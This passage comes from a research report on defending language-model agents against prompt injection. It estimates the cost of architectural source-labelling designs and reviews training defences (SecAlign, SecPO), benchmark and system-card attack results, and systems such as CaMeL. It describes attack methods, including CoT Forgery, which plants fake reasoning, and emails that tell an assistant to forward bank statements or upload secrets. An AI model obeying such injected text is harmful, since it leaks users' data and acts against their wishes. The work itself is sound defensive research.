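| Learning the ring labels | 105,000 | 1,024 | 2 | 215 million |
| Ignoring untrusted text | 60,200 | 2,048 | 3 | 370 million |

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 585 million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5.85 × 10⁸) = 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. The real number is lower because many examples are shorter than the maximum. Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens (pretraining is the main phase, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text). The retrofit therefore took at most 0.004 percent of the pretraining compute.

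An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of this speed, the retrofit takes about 62 chip-hours, or about 8 hours on the group's eight chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $125.

The first stage accounts for about $45 of this and protects the model's general ability. When the group skipped it, Llama 3 8B resisted attacks just as well, but its win rate against the original model fell from 48.8 to 28.7 percent.

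Heads of Security needs even less training. Shilov and colleagues trained the gates for GPT-OSS-20B in 256 steps, each with 64 pairs of responses. Each response had up to 4,096 tokens, so the training used at most 134 million tokens.

### Scaling up to a frontier model

The leading labs rarely publish what their training runs cost. In September 2026, Magic reported a cost of about $4 million for a run of 1.63 × 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's GB200 chips, or $2.5 million per 10²⁴ operations. A smaller run cost about $3.2 million per 10²⁴. These figures exclude the failed attempts and experiments that preceded the final runs.

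If a frontier pretraining run takes 10²⁷ operations, it costs $2.5 billion at the lower price. The true figure could easily be several times larger or smaller, and a lab's newest model does not always come from its largest run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

A retrofit that took 0.004 percent of this run's compute would cost $100,000, but a lab would probably need to spend more. ASIDE lost most of its ability to use tools after training on short single requests, so a frontier retrofit should include long conversations, many kinds of documents and tool calls. The estimate used here is 0.1 percent of the pretraining compute, or $2.5 million, with a range from 0.01 to 1 percent.

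The amount of extra training also depends on when the lab adds the design. After pretraining, labs train a model with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A lab that adds the source labels before this stage can teach the model to use tools and read labelled text at the same time, while a lab that adds them later may have to repeat some of the training.

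### Running a model with marks or gates

Source marking adds almost no compute to generating an answer. Llama 3.1 8B performs about 16 billion operations to read one token, and ASIDE's rotation changes 4,096 numbers once.

An attention bias also adds little computation. In Llama-3.3-70B, a head performs about 512 operations for each pair of tokens, and the bias adds one. Memory is the bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues expand their 16 numbers into a table with an entry for every pair of tokens so that they can use an existing kernel, the program that computes attention on the chip. At two bytes per entry, the table takes 8 megabytes for their 2,048-token training examples and would take 20 gigabytes for a 100,000-token conversation. Heads of Security would need a different table for each of the 64 heads in a layer, or about 1.3 terabytes.

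A lab would therefore write a kernel that looks up each gate as needed. It could also use a method that may be simpler, extending every key with three numbers that record the token's source and every query with the three biases that apply to its own source. Multiplying the two would then add the right bias to the score. Keys in Llama-3.3-70B have 128 numbers, so this would lengthen them by about 2 percent.

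### Separate experts

Giving untrusted text its own experts doesn't have to increase the compute per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open model, uses about 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If DeepSeek had duplicated the experts and sent each token to one set or the other, the model would have used the same number of parameters per token, and training it on the same number of tokens would have taken the same compute.

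The model would need more memory, though. If it had a trillion parameters, with 95 percent of them in experts and each stored in one byte, a second set of experts would add 0.95 terabytes. That is about 7 percent of the memory in one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks, which is manageable for a large provider but awkward for someone running the model on a few chips. If the model's own output is treated as trusted, the extra experts are used only while the model reads documents, and writing the answer takes no more computation than before.

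The larger cost is that each set of experts learns from fewer tokens. In the worst case, with an even split and nothing shared, the model would be only as good as one trained with half the compute. Magic's results show what that would do to its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Text | Loss at 1.58 × 10²³ operations | Loss at 1.63 × 10²⁴ | Estimated increase from halving the compute |
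|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.194 | 1.2% |
| Research papers | 0.407 | 0.383 | 1.9% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.647 | 0.587 | 3.0% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that loss falls by the same amount with each doubling between the two runs. A lab would have to spend $2.5 billion doubling its training compute to reverse the increases, even though they look small.

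The real loss should be smaller. Both sets of experts would share the attention layers, which learn from every token. Frontier models also see far more text than they need for efficient training, because labs prefer a smaller model trained for longer, which is cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts the excess at up to 100 times. A model trained for this long learns relatively little from the later tokens, so halving the number of tokens does less damage.

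A lab could avoid most of the problem by pretraining normally, copying the experts and then training both sets on labelled text. This would take an assumed 3 percent of the pretraining compute ($75 million), or 0.5 percent in the best case.

### Separate encoders

A separate encoder could make answers cheaper. Suppose Maria's request has 20 tokens, Tom's email has 1,000 and the answer has 200. A model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, because it does not adjust its parameters. Assume a decoder with 100 billion active parameters, and that cross-attention adds 10 percent to its work:

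| Model | Operations for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| Standard model reads everything | 2.44 × 10¹⁴ |
| Encoder of the same size reads the email | 2.48 × 10¹⁴ |
| Encoder a tenth of the size reads the email | 0.68 × 10¹⁴ |

The small encoder saves 72 percent, but it might miss things in the email that the large model would have understood.

Long tasks can reverse the saving if the encoder has to reread its whole input whenever a document arrives. With 20 tool results of 1,000 tokens each, it reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 210,000. A standard model reads only 20,000 because it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens.

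Encoding each document separately avoids this. A company could also encode its staff handbook once and use the result for every employee, because the encoder's output doesn't depend on the question. A standard model can usually reuse its stored keys and values for the handbook only when everything before it is also identical.

Training is the expensive part, because a new model from scratch would cost the full $2.5 billion and take several months. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) says outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three to four months. A lab could reduce the extra cost by using the design in a run it had already planned, but its next flagship model would then depend on an architecture that nobody has tested at that size.

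A lab could instead build both halves from a finished model, as Google did with T5Gemma. This is assumed to take 10 percent of the pretraining compute, or $250 million, and 2 percent in the best case.

### Labels for the training data

Ordinary web text has no source labels, as Zverev and colleagues note, and a lab has three ways to deal with this.

The cheapest option is to use labels only after pretraining, as the published retrofits do. Applications can supply some labelled text, and a language model can write more. Zhang and colleagues used Claude to write the documents and correct answers for their injection examples. If each of their 60,200 examples took 1,000 generated tokens, at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the set would have cost about $900. At the same price, a million agent conversations of 20,000 tokens each would cost $300,000. Paying people $20 per conversation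 to check a tenth of them would add $2 million.

A lab could also have a small model label the pretraining text. Processing 100 trillion tokens with a billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10²³ operations, or about $500,000 at Magic's price. But the labels might do harm. A web page that tells readers to run a command has no user or operator, so the small model would have to label the text by its wording. The main model would then learn to trust text worded like an instruction, which is the mistake that source labels are supposed to prevent.

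The third option is pretraining with source metadata, such as the address of each web page. Collecting this metadata takes almost no extra work, since the crawler already records it. It identifies where text came from, but not whether the text should be allowed to instruct the model. On a strict reading, all web text is untrusted, so the pathway for trusted text would get no training data from it.

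In a more promising variant, the lab would mark a random half of the passages as untrusted, so that the model learned to read equally well with either label. Later training would teach it which label carries authority. Because the labels would be random, the model could not connect them with any style of writing. This might have prevented the failure in which ASIDE misread a rotated email. It remains a proposal, and Zhang and colleagues leave pretraining with their own components to future work.

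Labs should not restrict pretraining to text whose origin they know. In small experiments, Patel and Han found that better data made training 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for better models. A lab that discarded good text because it had no label could lose much of that gain. The price table is therefore based on labs adding labels after pretraining, at an estimated cost of $2.3 million (range $300,000 to $10 million).

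### Attack training and interfaces

The designs work best after training on simulated attacks, and a serious lab would use attacks that adapt to the model. No one has published the cost of doing this for a frontier model, but a mathematics experiment offers a rough guide. Magic's largest model passed 90 percent on a competition exam after reinforcement learning that used about 0.2 percent of its pretraining compute. The same share of a frontier pretraining run would cost $5 million. The low estimate is zero, because labs such as OpenAI already train their models on such attacks and might only need to add the labels.

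The labels also have to reach the model. Chat interfaces already separate user messages from tool results, so a lab could label all tool results as untrusted by default. It would also need to let applications label part of a message, for example when Maria pastes in Tom's email. Protocols that connect models to tools would have to carry the labels, and software that shortens or merges text would have to preserve them. If five engineers spend a year on this, at $1 million each including overheads, it would cost $5 million.

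Customers would pay more in total. If 10,000 companies each spent one engineer-week on their applications, at an assumed $4,000 per week, they would spend $40 million.

### What lost capability costs

A lab that loses some capability can compensate with more compute or wait for its methods to improve. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* gives a way to estimate the extra compute. Among older models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase. A loss of p points therefore corresponds to:

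extra compute factor = 10^(p/12)

With attention gates, Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.5 points lower on MMLU-Pro when the prompt included solved questions. With ASIDE, GPT-OSS-20B scored 16.2 points lower in the same test. If MMLU-Pro follows the same trend, making up these losses would take 1.33 times and 22 times the compute, respectively. No lab would use 22 times the compute for this, so a loss that large in a retrofit is a reason to abandon the design or fix its training. However, both models kept their scores when the prompt had no solved questions, so the extra compute needed depends heavily on which test best represents customers' work.

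To turn compute into time, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient. They imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Taking seven:

delay in months = 7 × log₂(extra compute factor)

A factor of 1.33 comes to about three months, and a factor of 1.1 to one month.

Progress may now be much faster. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own code after pretraining. The measure, log-perplexity, is a form of loss, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. The change in pace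 affects the price in two opposite ways:

| | Earlier pace | Pace since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make up a loss of 0.01 in log-perplexity | 5.5 months | 23 days |
| Progress missed in a one-month delay | 0.002 | 0.013 |

When progress is fast, a small loss of quality matters less because the lab soon makes it up, but a month spent on testing matters more because competitors get further ahead in that time.

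The recent pace may not last. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A separation design could damage tool use without changing the loss.

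Scores for finished models avoid this problem. On Epoch AI's capability index, the leading score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or one point every 25 days. At that rate, a design that lowered a model's score by one point would set its developer back by almost a month.

By the same figures, a lab that fell one month behind at the earlier pace would need about 10 percent more training compute to catch up, or $250 million, not counting lost sales. If efficiency gains have sped up as much as OpenAI's loss curve, which nobody has shown, it would need twice the compute.

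### The price of each design

The estimates for all four designs include the data, attack training and interfaces, which together cost $2.3 million in the low case, $12.3 million in the middle case and $45 million in the high case. The other inputs differ by design, and all of them are assumptions. Each cell gives the low, middle and high values:

| Input | Source marking | Attention restriction | Separate experts | Separate encoders |
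|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training, as a share of pretraining | 0.01 / 0.1 / 1% | 0.01 / 0.1 / 1% | 0.5 / 3 / 100% | 2 / 10 / 100% |
| Kernels and other software | none | $1M / $3M / $10M | $5M / $10M / $30M | $10M / $30M / $100M |
| Extra compute needed to make up lost capability | 0 / 10 / 33% | 0 / 0 / 33% | 0 / 10 / 0% | 0 / 33 / 33% |
| Testing that delays the release, in months | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 3 |

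In the high case for separate experts, the doubled training run makes up for the lost capability but takes three to four months longer. The high case for separate encoders includes an extra run of the same length.

In the middle case, attention restriction would not delay a model's release, because the gates are separate from the original parameters and can be switched off. A lab could release its model on schedule, offer the gates a few weeks later, and turn them on only for applications that read untrusted text. Customers who used the gates might still get worse performance on their own tasks. The main version of ASIDE retrains the whole model, so a lab would have to either give every customer the retrained model or maintain two models.

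The delays below use the earlier rate of progress:

| Design | Low | Middle | High | Extra compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source marking | $3M, no delay | $15M, 6 weeks | $70M, 4 months | Almost none |
| Attention restriction | $4M, no delay | $18M, no delay | $80M, 4 months | Up to a few percent |
| Separate experts | $20M, 2 weeks | $100M, 2 months | $2.6B, 4–5 months | Almost none, but more memory |
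| Separate encoders | $60M, 1 month | $290M, 5 months | $2.6B, 9–10 months | From a large saving to a large increase |

Delay affects the estimate more than any other factor. Catching up after a six-week delay would take about $400 million of extra compute, more than 25 times the direct cost of source marking. Attention restriction is therefore probably the cheapest design overall, even though its direct cost is slightly higher.

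The compute needed for separate experts and encoders depends mainly on whether they can be retrofitted to an existing model. A retrofit would take a few percent of the compute of a full training run, but if it doesn't work, the lab would need a full run. A test on a mid-sized model would take a tiny fraction of a full run's compute and could resolve much of the uncertainty about whether retrofitting works.

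The size of the frontier run has less effect on the cost of the cheaper designs. If the run took 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁷, the middle estimate for separate encoders would fall from $290 million to about $63 million, but the estimate for source marking would fall only from $15 million to $8 million, because most of that $8 million is for people and data. Some of these costs would recur, since a lab that releases several models a year would have to repeat the training and testing for each.

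## What labs do now instead, and how well it works

A new architecture is worth building only if it stops attacks that get past the training, filters and permission checks labs already use. How well these defences work depends mostly on how hard the attacker tries. In results that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in September 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts got through to Claude Fable 5.1 about 1 percent of the time. An automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios, and had 200 attempts at each, got through in 38 of 40 scenarios.

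### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI ranks the system message first, then the application's developer, the user, and finally text from tools, such as Tom's email. The natural way to teach a model this ranking is reinforcement learning on conversations with conflicting instructions, rewarding the model whenever it obeys the higher-ranking one. OpenAI warns that the model may break a rule only because the rule was too complicated, that a judge model may misread a subtle conflict, and that a model can score well by refusing everything, without learning the ranking.

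IH-Challenge, a training dataset that OpenAI released in March 2026, gets around these problems with very simple tasks. A high-ranking message might tell the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-ranking message then tries to get some other answer out of it. A short program can check the reply, so the training needs no judge. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on these tasks and compared it with the original:

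| Test (higher is better) | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's rules against user attacks (TensorTrust) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding needless refusals (IH-Challenge) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Science exam (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Win rate in chat against the older model o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

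OpenAI presents the last three rows as evidence that capability did not suffer, but the chat win rate did drop slightly. Most of the tests involve users who try to override an operator, which is a different problem from a command in Tom's email. OpenAI reports that the trained model also resisted injections in tool results better on two further benchmarks, and it says the larger improvement was on a fixed set of attacks.

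### From SecAlign to SecPO

SecAlign, the defence that attention gates outperformed against most adaptive attacks, targets injections directly. Its training pairs a good answer, which follows the user's request, with a bad one, which follows a request inserted into the data. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches the model to prefer the good answer by minimising:

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

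margin = log [p(good | injected) / p₀(good | injected)] − log [p(bad | injected) / p₀(bad | injected)]

The probability that the model in training gives an answer is p, and the probability that the original model gives the same answer is p₀. The function σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a larger margin means a smaller loss. The constant β sets how close the model must stay to the original.

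Dividing by p₀ is meant to preserve the model's general ability. But *SecPO* traces much of SecAlign's weakness to this step, because the original model obeys injections and is therefore a poor model to stay close to. SecPO replaces both p₀ terms with the probabilities that the original model would give if the injection were absent:

margin = log [p(good | injected) / p₀(good | clean)] − log [p(bad | injected) / p₀(bad | clean)]

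The designers can calculate these because they inserted the injection themselves and still have the clean text.

Suppose there are only two possible answers and β is 1. With the injection, the original model gives the good answer 20 percent of the time. Without it, the figure is 99 percent. Partway through training, the new model gives the good answer 80 percent of the time despite the injection:

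| | DPO | SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for the good answer | 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 | 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.81 |
| Ratio for the bad answer | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 |
| Margin | 2.77 | −3.21 |
| Loss | 0.06 | 3.25 |

DPO compares the new model with one that usually obeyed the injection, and by that comparison training is nearly complete. SecPO compares the new model with one that almost never gave the bad answer, and its gradient at this point is about 16 times larger. The gradient has the same direction under both methods, but SecPO mainly gives more weight to the examples in which the injection changed the original model's preference most.

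SecPO's designers also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacker model proposed eight injections, the model in training answered them, and a judge model scored how far each answer went toward the attacker's goal. The attacker used the scores to improve its next eight, and after 30 rounds the model trained on the best of the 240. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. The team then reused the finished attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B in 7 hours on eight chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the two runs cost about $860 and $170, excluding fees for the attacker and judge models.

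The results for Qwen3.6-27B were:

| Test | No defence | SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, prewritten attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive, 800 attempts per case | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| SEP, adaptive, 800 attempts per case | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, trained attacker, 10 attempts per case | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDyn, prewritten attacks | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
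| AgentDojo tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

SecAlign blocked prewritten attacks almost as well as SecPO, but it did little better than no defence against adaptive ones. The team trained SecPO against a different adaptive method from those in the table, so its results don't simply reflect memorisation of the training attack. The team found no noticeable loss of utility across nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics.

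The 8.8 percent figure means the defence failed in seven of 80 cases, so the true rate could be a few points higher or lower. The team switched off the model's reasoning throughout and assumed the attacker could not see the parameters. Even so, SecPO raises the standard that a new architecture has to meet. Attention gates reduced the number of AgentDyn tasks that models completed, while SecPO left that number unchanged on Qwen. No one has tested both defences on the same model.

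The SecPO paper points out that the two approaches can also work together. Adding source marking at every layer to a preference-trained Llama 3.1 8B cut the success rate of gradient attacks from 13.0 to 2.8 percent, which hints at how much the combination might add. If source marking removed the same share of the attacks that still succeed against SecPO on AgentDojo, their success rate would fall from 8.8 to about 2 percent. This is a guess based on a different attack on a smaller model, but it is more useful to a lab than any comparison with an undefended model.

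### The figures in system cards

The leading labs report prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. The most widely quoted figures of 2026 come from a paragraph in Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The figures include results for OpenAI's and Meta's models as well as Anthropic's own.

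The test is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with several developers and the British and American government bodies that test AI. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people tried to make frontier models leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. The benchmark reuses the attacks that worked on many of the models. The version in the Opus 5 card had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. By September, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1, it had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios:

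| Model | Version | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | July | not given | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | not given | 9.2% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company in the September version. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent after 15 attempts.

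The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between the two versions. New attacks are one likely reason. Another is that in September Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's filters for dangerous content switched on, and those filters send some requests to an older model. The 2.0 percent that Schneier quoted applies to one set of attacks on one configuration.

If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.969¹⁵ = 38 percent of the time. The measured rate was 20 percent, so some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, and the success rate there was 4.1 percent after 15 attempts. No attack succeeded when the model worked through ordinary tools, as Maria's email assistant does.

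Models that took part in the competitions do worse on the benchmark because people had tailored attacks to them. Anthropic leaves those models out to make the comparison fair, so every figure in the table comes from attacks developed against other models. Someone who wanted to break into Maria's assistant would instead practise on the model it runs on.

OpenAI's own tests rank the three versions of GPT-5.6 in the opposite order from the Gray Swan benchmark. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the updated system card of August 2026 gives average success rates for injections in outside content of 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol is the most resistant (20.0 percent after 15 attempts) and Luna the least (43.9 percent). Attacks typed directly by a user succeeded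 against Sol only about 0.05 percent of the time in OpenAI's tests, so injections in outside content remain the harder problem.

Both companies have since released stronger models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and in November Anthropic announced a new version of Fable in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Attackers who practise on the target

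Anthropic also tests its models against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its successes. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new ones. In the July card, 0.56 percent of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, with these results in September:

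| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with injection filters | Scenarios broken with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

When a filter on Fable 5.1 detects a possible cyberattack, it passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as it did with about 64 percent of the requests in the test. All the successful attacks went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a break-in. Anthropic says this explains most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor. But the filter did not choose requests at random, and it may have left Fable 5.1 with the milder attacks. Customers would also have received the answers from Opus 4.8, so the higher figure,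 which includes them, is the relevant one for customers. Opus 5 and the original Fable 5 did fail on some requests they answered themselves.

Anthropic calls this test very permissive, because real attackers don't know the exact task in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair point about an attack on Maria in particular, but it is weaker for a popular product, since anyone can subscribe, practise on their own account for as long as they like, and then send the finished attack to thousands of inboxes.

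Fixed tests have made models look more secure than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study of adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, is the usual reference. Ye and colleagues cite it for the finding that human attackers often succeeded close to 100 percent of the time against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

Ye and colleagues propose that a model can resist an injection either because it detects that the text came from a tool or because it recognises a familiar kind of attack, such as a request for a file of passwords. Only the first kind of resistance should hold up against a new attack. To tell the two apart, they invented an attack called CoT Forgery, which adds a passage that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the model should comply.

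In a test with 100 attacks per model, an agent had to summarise a web page containing an instruction to upload a file of secrets. Ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time, except against GPT-OSS-20B, where the rate was 26 percent. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rate to 56 to 70 percent. In a separate test with harmful requests in chat, it hardly mattered how plausible the reasoning was. Absurd justifications, such as that a request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60 percent of the time, and plausible ones 63 percent. The models seem to have treated the forged reasoning as a conclusion they had already reached.

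This supports the case for source labels, because a label would mark the forged reasoning as outside text whatever its style. But the models in these experiments date from 2025, and their developers had not trained them on this attack. SecPO's resistance to unfamiliar attack methods suggests that better training can teach a model more than how to recognize known attacks. Nobody has yet used the probes from the role confusion experiments to check whether a SecPO model identifies the source of text more accurately or has learned a broader set of warning signs.

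### Software around the model

Anthropic's auto mode consists mostly of two safeguards outside the main model. One checks each tool result before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. The other checks the model's proposed tool calls and blocks dangerous ones.

The first safeguard has improved considerably. In an earlier browser-agent test, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time with no safeguards, 7.6 percent with the old ones and 1.4 percent with an improved set. In the newer browser tests, auto mode cut the success rate to zero for Opus 5 in 129 scenarios and for Fable 5.1 in 110, with ten attempts per scenario.

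The Opus 5 result led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is good evidence that the success rate for these attacks is below about 0.25 percent. But according to the September card, the attacks came from tests against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who practises against auto mode itself. The stronger version of Shade still broke 36 of 40 coding scenarios with the first safeguard in place.

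The safeguards can also interfere with one another. The cyberattack filter is meant to prevent misuse of Fable 5.1, but it made some injections more likely to succeed by passing requests to an older model. Anthropic says it is working on this.

Filters and trained models both depend on recognising bad text. A stricter approach is to fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send the address of the venue in Tom's email to the caterer:

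1. A model that sees only Maria's request writes a short program. It says to fetch Tom's latest email, extract an address from it and send the address to the caterer.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records that the address came from Tom's email.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the sources of the values against a policy. For example, it might ask Maria before sending anything to a recipient whose name came from an email.

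If Tom's email also says to forward Maria's bank statements, the program won't forward them, because it has no step for that and the model that read the email cannot add one. The email can still supply a false address, a limit shared by every design based on separation.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for the same kind of agent without it, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. At those prices, a task with 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost $0.48 without CaMeL and about $1.35 with it. A company that needed CaMeL's guarantee and ran a million such tasks a month would pay an extra $870,000 a month. In about a year and a half, that would add up to the estimated direct cost of retrofitting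 source marking, though a different party would bear that cost.

The bigger restriction is on tasks whose steps depend on what the model reads. If Maria says "read Tom's email and do what he asks", the program cannot contain the right steps, because it is written before the model has read the email. The AgentDyn tasks have the same problem, since agents have to adapt to what they find.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a somewhat more flexible system. The agent plans as it goes, but every piece of information carries a label for how trustworthy and confidential it is. FIDES can store an untrusted tool result in a variable that the planning model cannot see, and a separate model can answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email mentions a date. If the planning model does read untrusted text, its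 later actions inherit the untrusted label, and a policy can block the risky ones.

The simplest restriction is to remove a tool. If an assistant can read Maria's email but cannot send anything, it cannot leak her email by sending it to someone, whatever Tom writes. The restriction also prevents the assistant from confirming the projector when Maria wants it to.

Like the new architectures, CaMeL and FIDES rely on a record of where each piece of text came from. A company that adopts either will have to label its sources anyway, and could then pass those labels to a model with source marking or attention gates with little extra work. That removes one obstacle to adopting such a model. But a company whose agents follow a fixed plan under a strict policy already has a guarantee that no retrofit can match, so it has less to gain from a separated model. Separated models are most useful to companies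 whose agents must plan as they go.

### What the defences cost in fidelity

An assistant can resist an injection and still get the task wrong. Suppose Maria asks for a Spanish translation of an email from Tom that contains the sentence "Please reply to confirm". The assistant fails if it obeys the sentence and sends a reply, or if it leaves the sentence out of the translation. Most security tests count only the reply as a failure.

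*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model obeys inserted text, processes it as data, or ignores it. In one example, the model must list every university in a document into which someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" If the answer contains "California", the model obeyed the question. If the list includes Stanford, the model processed the question as part of the document, which is correct. If Stanford is missing, the model ignored it. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not obey, and fidelity measures how often it kept the inserted content that the task needed.

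The researchers evaluated 48 configurations on 1,168 examples of translation, editing, extraction and counting. None scored high on both measures. The versions of Llama 3.1 8B allow a direct comparison between trained defences and source marking:

| Version | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| ISE | 86.0% | 79.7% |
| ASIDE | 94.3% | 75.3% |
| SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
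| DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |

DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the input. ISE and ASIDE kept slightly more of the text than SecAlign but stopped fewer injections, so marking sources did not remove the trade-off between the two. This is disappointing, because a model that can distinguish where a sentence came from should be able to translate it without obeying it or leaving it out.

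Commercial models showed the same pattern but were less secure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2 percent on security and 67.7 percent on fidelity, while GPT-5.4 scored 74.0 and 83.2 percent. These models are several generations old.

The loss probably comes from the training method. SecAlign and SecPO both train the model to prefer the answer the original model gave without the injection. In a translation task, that answer omits the injected sentence, so the model is rewarded for acting as if the sentence did not exist. SecPO even defines its ideal model as one that responds exactly as it would if the injection were absent. Its nine utility benchmarks would not detect the loss, because their ordinary tasks don't require a model to preserve text that looks like an attack.

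Better training examples seem to fix much of the problem. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer processing an injected sentence over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. Fidelity on editing tasks, which were not in the training data, rose from 46.5 to 83.2 percent, and security stayed above 99 percent. A lab would not need a new architecture to do this. The same examples might also improve models with source labels, which were also trained on data that rewarded ignoring injected sentences.

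Fidelity matters more in some jobs than in others. A translation service that silently drops sentences is defective, but for an agent that makes payments, occasionally losing a harmless sentence may be acceptable if it prevents the agent from sending money to a stranger.

### What labs have said about changing the architecture

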